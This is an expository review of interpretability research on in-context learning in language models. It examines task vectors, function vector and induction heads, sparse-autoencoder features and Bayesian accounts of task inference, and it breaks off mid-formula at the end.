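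In three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, researchers found that each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. About twenty heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B write the class of the preceding sentence into the label token's state, where it serves as a key. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the query with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

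Two experiments on Qwen3-4B separate the role of the keys from that of the values. In the first, Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. The log-probability advantage of the correct label fell by 2.87 nats, which lowers its odds against the other label by a factor of about 18. The keys at the label tokens in the upper layers accounted for 2.35 nats of this drop. Substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed the advantage by only 0.08 nats. In the second experiment, they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, and the values in the same layers accounted for 86% of the effect.

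Attention to the demonstrations therefore depends on the query here, whereas in the Gemma 2 tasks it did not. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Naming a capital requires the relation, which the last token can get from any valid demonstration, while answering "foo" requires the label from a demonstration of the right class. In the second case, no single vector for the whole mapping has to reach the last token, so a search for one could miss much of how a model classifies text. This may partly explain why extracted vectors did so much worse on the classification benchmarks of Kwon and colleagues than on word-level tasks.

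### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

The experiments on links show which positions exchange information but show little about its form. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) examined the states themselves in Gemma 1 2B, an earlier model of the same family. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as the names of countries.

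Applied directly to a task vector, the autoencoder returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. One likely reason is that a task vector averages the states from many prompts and so doesn't resemble the single states on which the autoencoder trained. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore kept adjusting the weights θ of the features to minimise

L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

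The first term measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers to zero-shot prompts with the reconstructed vector added. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features while largely preserving the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features were specific to one task, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their total activation falls on the arrows, where the model is about to produce an output. In ordinary text, they also activate just before a task is completed. The antonym feature, for example, activates on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding one such feature to a zero-shot prompt usually helped the model with one task or a few closely related ones. Several translation tasks shared a general translation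 feature, so something else must specify the language.

A second set, the task-detection features, has about 97% of its activation on output tokens and responds once the task is complete. In Gemma 1 2B, the most useful detection features were at layer 11, one layer before the execution features studied. Removing the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed made the matching execution features much weaker. This fits the route found in Gemma 2, where evidence forms at the outputs and then moves to the token before the next answer.

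The connection was unusually weak for two of the 23 tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The detection feature for the "-ing" task also responds to "sending" in ordinary phrases such as "by sending our help desk an email", where no other form of the verb appears. It may detect only the type of the output rather than the output's relation to the input. Some other detection features could have the same limitation, since a feature that responds to country names doesn't distinguish "capital to country" from "landmark to country".

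To measure how much of the behaviour their features explain, Kharlapenko and colleagues used

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's performance, C the set of features they keep, M the whole model and ∅ the model with all the candidate features removed. A circuit of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, had an average faithfulness of 0.6. So it recovered 60% of the performance that removing everything would cost, and the remaining 40% depended on something else. They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, because their method of estimating each feature's effect was unreliable in earlier layers. They also treated all the outputs in a prompt as one type of token, so their circuit can't show whether later demonstrations depend on earlier ones.

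### Decodable at most tokens, transferable at few

A task representation is decodable if a probe can read the task from it, and transferable if inserting it into a zero-shot prompt makes the model perform the task. A representation can be decodable without being transferable. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) measured both properties at the same tokens in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models.

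Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. The letters, colons and line breaks are the same for every task, so any information about the task at those tokens must have come from elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and formatting token to distinguish 14 simple tasks. Once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, the probes were almost perfect at nearly every formatting token, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Vocabulary could explain some of this, since a probe could identify the capitals task from a list of countries. But the probes also did well on nine tasks that all used lists of words from the same vocabulary.

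Li and colleagues then copied the state from each formatting token to the corresponding token of a zero-shot prompt, at whichever layer worked best. Only the state from the colon just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task. The other states had almost no effect on most tasks. Some of the exceptions probably occurred because the answer began with the same token as the input.

They describe the decodable state as "inert", but failing this test doesn't show that a state is unused. An attention head at a later position can use the state, although the zero-shot prompt may give it no opportunity to do so. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the states at the output tokens matter through later positions, because cutting their links to the last token destroys performance on the task.

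Kharlapenko and colleagues transferred a task through an output token by putting a made-up input-output pair before the query and adding a detection feature at the made-up output. This improved the model's predictions on the matching task. Li and colleagues also found that moving the state at the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks. So whether a representation transfers depends on where researchers insert it as well as on what it contains.

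The decodable and transferable representations also overlap. Probes trained only on the other formatting tokens identified the task at the colon before the answer with perfect accuracy for simple tasks and about 75–80% accuracy for list operations. So the decodable signal is still present at that colon, where the transferable representation also appears. In the 27B Gemma model, the probes' directions for simple tasks lay 40–60% within the 20 main directions along which the transferable states varied, compared with 10–25% for most list operations.

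### How the representation changes with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested whether the state before the answer accumulates evidence by extracting task vectors from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. On 12 of the 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations gave higher zero-shot accuracy. This accuracy rose roughly in step with accuracy using the demonstrations themselves, so a single state can summarise evidence from many examples.

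As the number of demonstrations grew, the vectors for a task also tended to vary less from prompt to prompt in the Gemma models, but they varied more in some of the Qwen3 models. Better performance therefore doesn't require the vectors to converge.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports a related build-up for abstract patterns such as ABA, where the tokens are arbitrary. With one example, Gemma 2 2B continues the pattern correctly only 17% of the time, but patching already reveals the heads responsible. Individual heads' causal contributions grow up to eightfold between one example and ten. Inserting the heads' activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raises accuracy to 88%. Much of the circuit is therefore present before the model performs well, and further examples strengthen its effect.

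### Tasks that one vector does not cover

The two exceptions among the 14 tasks both involve counting. In one, the model counts the colours in a list of three words, so "snake, gold, indigo" gives "two". In the other, it counts the fruit. All three Gemma models improved substantially with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the task vector recovered less than half of their accuracy.

Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not store in one place. This can't fully explain the results, because in the Qwen3 models the vector also recovered less than half of the accuracy on English-to-French translation and on picking the first of five words, and neither task involves counting. Overwriting a state may also delete information about the query that the model needs, but counting remained difficult even with function vectors,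 which leave the existing state in place. The researchers could test this only on Qwen3 because they could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3.

Another limit appears in the mixed tasks, where the model has to do something different with each word. For example, it has to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes" by giving an antonym, a capital and a French translation. A vector taken from the colon before the answer let the model produce the first part but not the rest. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the vector often supported several words of output when the task repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list. The vector seems to cover a stretch of text with a single task, with the model forming the next representation only when it needs it.

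When Li and colleagues inserted the colon's state at a comma between parts of the answer to a zero-shot prompt, the next part was almost never correct. When they instead inserted the state from the matching comma in a prompt with eight demonstrations, accuracy on the next part rose to between 20% and 46%, depending on the model. This is still lower than for the same operations on their own, so the task information may be split between the colon and the commas.

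All these tests change one layer at a time, and most change one token. They would miss a representation spread over several layers or tokens if no part of it works alone. This is a realistic possibility, since Cheng and Zhang could switch some tasks only by changing all the output tokens together. The tasks here also have clear boundaries, often marked by punctuation. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for ordinary requests, such as one to summarise a report politely and mention the main risks, where it is harder to say where one task ends and the next begins.

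### Models trained from scratch

The language models above learned from large collections of text, which makes it hard to tell why they form task vectors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, so that they could vary the conditions. In their main task, each input x is a list of six numbers and each output is

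y = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The six weights in w differ from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. An ideal task vector would therefore encode w.

A three-layer model did form a usable vector. When the researchers took the state at an output token and inserted it into a prompt with only a query, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The model still did somewhat better with the demonstrations. The result relied on using 50 prompts with the same w, as vectors extracted from a single prompt were no better than chance.

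The vector appeared only when inputs and outputs followed each other directly. When Yang and colleagues put a separator between them during training, like the arrow in the prompts of Hendel's group, none of four extraction methods found a usable vector. They suggest that a language model can use the arrow to summarise the task because it has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means, whereas for a model trained only on numbers, the separator is just an extra position.

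The vector was also harder to locate in deeper models. In the three-layer model, it was mostly at the second layer, but in models with five or six layers, no single layer reliably contained it. At eight layers, inserting a vector barely helped on this task and two others, although the models could learn all three from demonstrations. Yang and colleagues think a deeper model can approximate the least-squares solution, the standard way to fit such weights, directly while it processes the query. Such a model would not need to store w in one place.

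Bakalova and colleagues found that depth also affects how much a model needs links between demonstrations. They trained transformers on a similar regression task with 20 numbers per input, removing some of the attention links throughout training. With aggregation alone, shallow models did much worse than models with all their links. Restoring the links among outputs closed most or all of the gap. Deeper models needed these links less, possibly because they can do more of the computation at the last position.

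Yang and colleagues then changed the training so that the model had to form a task vector. They added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = error with demonstrations + error with only the query and the state h from layer l

The state h comes from the demonstrations, so the model can reduce the second error only by storing the task in h. In the eight-layer models, the inserted vector now worked almost as well as the demonstrations, as long as l was a middle or late layer. Performance with the demonstrations themselves stayed about the same, but improved on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the task changed after the first few demonstrations.

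Two models with the same architecture can learn from demonstrations about equally well even though only one stores the task in a state that researchers can extract. Failing to find a task vector is therefore weak evidence that a model has not inferred the task. The two models are tiny and their tasks are artificial, so they can't show how often large language models spread a task over many states.

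## Whether the task is computed or copied

A vector that makes a model name capitals may represent the relation between a country and its capital, but it could also be a by-product of copying from the demonstrations, a list of likely answers, or a substitute for one typical demonstration. Each of these alternatives would explain some of the successes described so far. They differ in which attention heads should matter, what the vector should contain, and which tasks it should fail to make the model perform.

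### How an induction head copies

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head matches the current token against this information, attends to "sat" and raises its score. This procedure doesn't use the words' meanings, so it works even for tokens that never occurred together in training.

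Olsson and colleagues identified these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition can help a model predict what comes next. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used such sequences to give every head an induction score. They took 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeated them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. They then added up the attention that the head pays from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence:

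S = Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 50

Dividing by the head's total attention and averaging over 1,000 sequences gives a value between 0 and 1. A head that always puts 40% of its attention on the right token scores 0.4. The score measures only where a head attends, but the definition Olsson and colleagues use also requires the head to make the attended token more likely.

In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →", an induction head at the final arrow would attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo" because they followed the earlier arrows. Copying either one gives a wrong answer.

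Function vector heads attend to the same positions as heads that copy. Todd and colleagues found that their ten heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, and that three of the ten also follow repetitions in random text. We therefore can't tell from attention patterns alone whether a head copies "Paris" or passes on what "Paris" and "Tokyo" have in common.

### Removing heads of each kind

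Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 tasks. They selected function vector heads on 26 of the tasks and tested the models on the other 19. For each kind, they took the highest-scoring 2% of heads, or about 20 of the 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was both a function vector head and an induction head, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The function vector and induction scores are still correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. An experiment that removes induction heads may therefore also remove some task information.

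They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over all the tasks, which deletes whatever differs between tasks. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did.

A second experiment removed each kind of head but spared the top 2% of the other kind, since some heads might do both jobs. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did little more harm than removing random ones. Most of the harm from removing induction heads in the first experiment therefore came from heads that score high on both measures. Removing function vector heads still cut accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew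 with model size.

This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict mainly to how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, the result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. In these models, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger.

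The comparison isn't entirely even, because Yin and Steinhardt chose function vector heads for their effect on tasks with demonstrations and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. A head that matches words only by meaning could score low on random tokens, so it might not be removed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism, but weaker evidence against the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

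### Heads that change their job during training

The correlation between the scores may come from how the heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function vector scores.

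One explanation is that heads learn induction first and then build on it. A head that already attends to the outputs of earlier pairs can more easily learn to extract what those outputs have in common. The models also began to improve at tasks with demonstrations around the time induction heads appeared, so copying may account for their first gains.

Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. The stepping-stone account also doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would prevent induction heads from forming during training and check whether function vector heads still appear.

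### Whether the vector is a list of likely answers

Even if function vector heads don't copy words from the prompt, the vector they produce could just favour a class of words. If it raised the probability of every capital city, the query "Egypt" might be enough to single out Cairo. Todd and colleagues checked which words a function vector favours by passing it through the step that normally turns a model's final state into next-token probabilities.

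For most tasks, the favoured words were possible answers. The vector for capitals gave Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the one for labelling film reviews gave "positive" and "negative". The vector for antonyms instead gave words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the one for translation into French gave meaningless fragments.

They then tested whether these words explain the vector's effect. Let D(v) be the probabilities obtained from a vector v, and Qₖ the function vector's own probabilities restricted to its k most probable tokens. They searched for a new vector

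v̂ₖ = the v that minimises CE(Qₖ, D(v))

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. With k = 100, the match was nearly perfect. If the function vector were only a list of likely words, the new vector should work about as well. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
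|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A vector that favours the original's top 100 tokens keeps about 70% of the original's accuracy on capital cities, but almost none on antonyms, capitalisation and French. Capital cities, the report's standard example, are therefore a poor example for this question, because much of the effect could come from favouring city names, with the query determining which one is produced. The capital-city results also vary by 15 to 19 percentage points between runs, so the better result with 100 tokens than with all of them may not mean much.

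The last column is weak evidence for the word-list reading, even though matching all 50,000 tokens restores most of the effect for antonyms and French. A vector has only a few thousand entries, so 50,000 probabilities nearly determine its direction. Matching them all comes close to copying the vector itself, including any information unrelated to likely answers.

The vector's effect on individual words is clearer evidence that, even for capitals, its effect depends on the query. Todd and colleagues measured how much the capitals vector changed each word's log-probability. If the vector applied a fixed list of boosts, the difference between two words' gains would be the same for every query. With the query "South Africa", the first token of "Pretoria" gained 4.7 and "London" gained 1.3, a difference of 3.4. With "Syria", "London" gained 2.2, and the five most-boosted tokens gained between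 3.8 and 4.9. Those five included "Damascus" but not the start of "Pretoria", which can therefore have gained at most 1.6 more than "London".

### Why a fixed shift between words is not enough

Word embeddings suggest another simple mechanism. In some models, the step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly the same as the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo", so adding one fixed vector to a country gives its capital. Todd and colleagues point out that this can't work for antonyms. If adding a turns "big" into "small", it must also turn "small" into "big":

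big + a = small and small + a = big, so 2a = 0

The shift a would then be zero, and the two words would be identical. The days of the week lead to the same contradiction, because adding the same shift seven times would have to return to the starting day. Yet when the query is "Sunday", GPT-J answers "Monday" with the next-item vector and "Saturday" with the previous-item vector. Without either vector, it repeats "Sunday". Later layers must therefore do more than add the vector to the query word.

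The vector's loss of effect at late layers supports the same conclusion, but vectors trained directly for accuracy weaken that argument. Yang and colleagues found that their trained vectors remained partly effective at late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reached 83% accuracy at the middle layer, compared with about 37% for extracted vectors. Later layers transformed the trained vectors largely linearly, rotating them towards directions for task-related words or, near the end of the model, mostly changing their size.

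These results show that a vector's failure at late layers is poor evidence about how it works at earlier ones. They don't establish that extracted vectors work by favouring particular answers, because a vector trained for a late layer may only be able to work that way, and four of the seven tasks had only a few permitted labels.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a vector contains separate parts for separate aspects of a task, it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy gives "Italy", First-Capital gives "Rome" and Last-Copy gives "France". They then constructed a vector for a fourth task, whose answer is "Paris":

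Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

If each vector is the sum of a position part and an operation part, subtracting First-Copy removes "first" and "copy" and leaves "last" and "capital". The next table compares the constructed vector with one extracted from demonstrations of the combined task and with the demonstrations themselves.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: sum |
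|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| First letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |

GPT-J named the last country's capital almost twice as often when given the summed vector as when given ten demonstrations of that task. It could apparently do both parts of the task, but often failed to infer the combination from the examples. In Llama 2 70B, the summed vector did at least as well as the extracted vector on all eight operations tested.

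The successes also count against the word-list reading. Any country can come first or last, so First-Capital and Last-Capital have the same possible answers. A list of likely answers therefore couldn't determine which item the model should use.

Adding the vectors often fails, however. In GPT-J, the sum scored below 10% on the antonym and French tasks. In Llama 2 13B, it scored only 37% on capitals, compared with 73% for the extracted vector. Position and operation therefore seem to be separable for some tasks in some models, and the results do not improve steadily with model size.

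### Whether the vector acts as one demonstration

A vector could depend on the query, and even support addition, without representing a rule. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed by mixing the ones in the prompt. They renamed the idea "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" when they published the paper at a conference in 2026.

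Their argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that turns matches into shares adding up to 1. Inputs and outputs are lists of numbers, and the task is y = Wx, with a new matrix W in every prompt. In this setting, the best single layer predicts, up to a constant,

ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x), summed over the n demonstrations

Each demonstration contributes its output yᵢ to the prediction, weighted by how well its input xᵢ matches the query x. With several demonstrations, the mixture of outputs can change with the query.

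Dong and colleagues then put an empty token between each input and output, in place of the arrow. They proved that training has stationary points, where the loss is locally flat, at which the first layer fills each arrow with a weighted mixture of the demonstrations:

x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ

The weights βᵢ are the same for inputs and outputs, so the mixture has the form of a demonstration. Trained networks came close to this solution. When researchers insert the arrow's state into a zero-shot prompt, this mixture is the only demonstration available, and the prediction becomes

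ŷ = ȳ (x̄ · x)

Every answer is now a multiple of the same ȳ, so the query can change the answer's size or sign but not its direction. The mapping from query to answer is called rank one.

Such a mapping can't exchange two unrelated items. Suppose it turns x into y and y into x. Both results are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the mapping to y then gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1 and the mapping can only copy x or negate it.

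To test this in a language model, Dong and colleagues mixed each task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". The next table shows Llama 7B's accuracy when given either ten demonstrations or a task vector taken from them.

| Task | One direction: demonstrations | One direction: vector | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
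| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| "go" and "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| "go" and "went" | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

With mixed letters, the vector led to the right letter but the wrong case. The two tasks that still worked after mixing were copying, at 98%, and antonyms, at 73% compared with 83% from demonstrations. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as the case y = −x, so the antonym result fits their prediction.

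The uppercase result is hard to dismiss, because the model solves the mixed task perfectly from demonstrations but loses nearly half its accuracy with the vector. The tests with "went" and French are less clear, because the model succeeds only about half the time even with demonstrations.

But a vector would also fail on mixed prompts if it represented a single familiar operation, because those prompts require two operations and a condition for choosing between them. This would also explain why antonyms succeed, since "give the opposite" is one familiar task in both directions. The explanation doesn't require assuming that the representations of antonyms are negatives of each other.

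Taken literally, the linear argument also rules out an observed result. If every answer were a multiple of one ȳ, no vector could turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet the vector did this 91% of the time. The model's own knowledge of letters must supply what the vector does not. The vector could still be acting as a demonstration, since a single real demonstration can also prompt a model to use what it knows. But if the model's knowledge contributes to the answer, the rank-one limit no longer follows from the mathematics alone.

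Comparing the vector with actual demonstrations is a more direct test. In small linear models, it performed much like one demonstration. In Llama 13B, a vector taken from ten demonstrations averaged 72% over five groups of tasks, about the same as two ordinary demonstrations in the prompt (73%). It beat one ordinary demonstration in four of the groups and roughly tied in the fifth. This doesn't refute the idea that the vector acts like one demonstration, since a well-chosen mixture could be worth more than a typical example. But it does leave "one demonstration" without an exact meaning in a large model.

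Dong and colleagues also replaced every arrow in a prompt with a separate task vector, reasoning that extra vectors would act as extra demonstrations. On mixed tasks, this raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points over replacing the last arrow alone. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) likewise report evidence for several specific vectors rather than a single one.

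The idea of a mixed demonstration is partly compatible with that of a task representation. Averaging many pairs of countries and capitals blurs the individual places and keeps what the pairs share, which fits the finding that Gemma 2 performs just as well when other valid pairs replace the originals. The two ideas differ on how much structure survives the averaging, and the mixed tasks suggest that a conditional rule often doesn't survive.

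### Finding a negation and finding what it negates

Most of these tasks map one word to another and require little grammar. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests models on two tasks that use sentences from reviews. In one, the model has to extract the negating word. In the other, it has to identify the scope, which is the part of the sentence that the word negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often".

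They used both extraction methods on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and tested the vectors only on sentences the models had handled correctly with ten demonstrations. The best accuracy for finding the negating word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For finding the scope, it ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, method and answer format.

Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that models form a faithful vector for finding the negating word. There is reason to doubt this, because with ten demonstrations GPT-J reached 62.0% accuracy and Qwen3-4B 64.3%, while the paper's baseline of always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the sentences. If the models' correct answers were mostly "not", a vector that simply favoured this word would score well, so the word-list reading could be right here.

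The result on scope is more informative, at least for Qwen3-4B. When the model had to write out the scope, it scored 76.0% with demonstrations, compared with 55.7% for always giving the negating word and everything after it. So the model learned something from the demonstrations that the vector mostly failed to carry. The scope is usually several words long, and the model may need new task information as it writes them, as in the multi-part tasks of Li and colleagues. But length isn't the whole explanation, because the vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. That format was hard even with demonstrations (24.5% and 32.6% accuracy).

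### Selecting a known rule or inferring a new one

The model computes the task representation in the sense that it combines several demonstrations into a state that later layers apply to the query, producing an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Copying can't explain this, and a list of likely answers explains only some tasks. But the model may have used the demonstrations to select a rule it had learned in training, rather than working out the rule from them.

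Most of the evidence is about how large models select tasks they already learned in training, such as naming capitals, forming plurals or giving antonyms. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found that as models learn to encode different tasks as separable states, their in-context learning improves, and that the quality of this encoding predicts their performance. We would expect this if demonstrations help the model identify a task it already learned to represent in training.

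Demonstrations can also fail to select a rule that the model is able to apply. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026), a small network summarises the demonstrations and uses the summary to adjust the middle layer of GPT-2 XL for each query. When turning past-tense verbs into the present tense, GPT-2 XL was right 13% of the time with ten demonstrations and 85% with the trained adjustment. Jhingran left GPT-2 XL's weights unchanged and tested the adjustment on verbs that the small network had not been trained on, so GPT-2 XL probably had most of the ability already.

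In the smaller GPT-2 Large, the network's accuracy fell to 6% or less when it was given a summary from the wrong task, and to almost zero on a task left out of its training. The summary could therefore select a trained task but not specify a new one. This limit was found in a small network trained on a few tasks, and the language model may not share it.

Jhingran also concludes that rules can move from the prompt into such an adjustment but arbitrary pairings can't, because the adjustment reached only 35% on antonyms in GPT-2 XL, compared with 80% from demonstrations. That seems too broad, since a plain task vector reached 73% on antonyms in Llama 7B. Jhingran also takes the rank-one limit to rule out a fixed vector for ordinary inflection and translation. Dong's own results contradict this, since a fixed vector in Llama 7B correctly made changes like "go" to "going" 95% of the time.

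The clearest evidence that a transformer can infer something new comes from the small models trained on regression, which can't have stored every possible set of weights during training. Even in these models, training has fixed the kind of rule, a weighted sum, and the prompt determines only the weights. Inference and selection can therefore occur together, and small transformers can do either depending on their training.

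A suitable test for a large language model would use a rule that is unlikely to occur in its training text, such as squaring a number and reversing the digits of the result. The demonstrations could be 4→61, 5→52 and 6→63, with the query 7 and the answer 94. If the model answered correctly, this would show that it can combine squaring and reversing in a way that was probably absent from its training. If a vector taken from that prompt then led the model to produce 94 when given 7 without the demonstrations, the vector would have to encode the combination rather than just identify one familiar operation.

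## Weighing several candidate tasks at once

Whether a model selects a familiar rule or infers a new one, the first demonstrations usually fit several rules. In the number prompt, squaring, tripling and adding 6 all fit 3→9. A model could pick one of these rules and switch when a later demonstration contradicts it, or it could keep all three, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as demonstrations arrive. The Bayesian account of in-context learning describes models as doing the latter, with the task as a hidden variable and the demonstrations as evidence about it.

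*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) traces in-context learning to the training text. If each stretch of that text has a hidden concept, such as its topic or format, a model predicts the next word better when it infers that concept. The demonstrations in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer it in the same way. In experiments with artificial training text, this hidden structure was crucial for in-context learning.

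### Bayes' rule on the number prompt

The prior P(k) is the probability of rule k before any demonstration. The likelihood P(yᵢ | xᵢ, k) is the probability that rule k turns the input xᵢ into the output yᵢ. Together they give the posterior, which is the probability of rule k given the demonstrations D:

P(k | D) = P(k) · Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, k) / C

C is the number that makes the posteriors of all the rules add up to 1. For the seven number rules, each likelihood is 1 if the rule gives the demonstrated output and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the posteriors for two priors. In the first, all the rules are equally likely. In the second, "times 3" is three times as likely as each of the others, as it might be if the training text contained more tripling than squaring.

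| Rule | Equal prior | After 3→9 | After 4→16 | Unequal prior | After 3→9 | After 4→16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1 |
| times 3 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 3/9 | 3/5 | 0 |
| plus 6 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 0 |
| each of the other four | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |

With the unequal prior, the three rules that fit 3→9 have weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 1/9. These add up to 5/9, and dividing each by that sum gives 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5.

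To answer a query x, a Bayesian predictor averages over the rules:

P(y | x, D) = Σₖ P(y | x, k) · P(k | D)

After 3→9 and with equal priors, the possible answers to the query 5 are 25, 15 and 11, each with probability 1/3. This prediction averages the probabilities that the rules assign to each answer. Averaging the answers would give 17, which fits none of the three remaining rules. With the unequal prior, 15 is the most likely answer, with probability 3/5. A model with that prior would probably get the query wrong after one demonstration and right after two.

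Likelihoods can also fall between 0 and 1. Suppose each demonstration has a 10% chance of being wrong, with the errors spread evenly over 99 other numbers. With equal priors, the probability of "square" is then about 0.996 after both demonstrations, and the rules that one of them contradicts keep a small probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model trained on many tasks can learn how much to rely on the examples as well as how to fit them.

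A language model learns its prior over tasks from training. If the training tasks follow some distribution, the best predictions average over the candidate tasks, so a network trained to predict well should approximate those averages without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that training also sets the balance between prior and evidence, so users can't adjust it directly.

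A network could produce the right averages without containing anything that resembles the weights on the candidate tasks. To check for these weights, researchers have to examine the network's internal states in a setting where they can calculate the correct posterior.

### Looking for the weights in the residual stream

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of sequence. In the first, each task is a biased six-sided die, and the sequence is a series of rolls. In the second, each task is a set of six regression weights, and the sequence alternates between inputs and slightly noisy outputs. In the third, each task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next symbol that depend only on the current one. The input never identifies the task.

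Evidence accumulates gradually in these sequences. If one die rolls a six half the time and another rolls a six one time in six, each six triples the odds in favour of the first die.

Yan and colleagues propose that the state at position t has three parts:

hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜ,ₖ θₖ + ν(sₜ)

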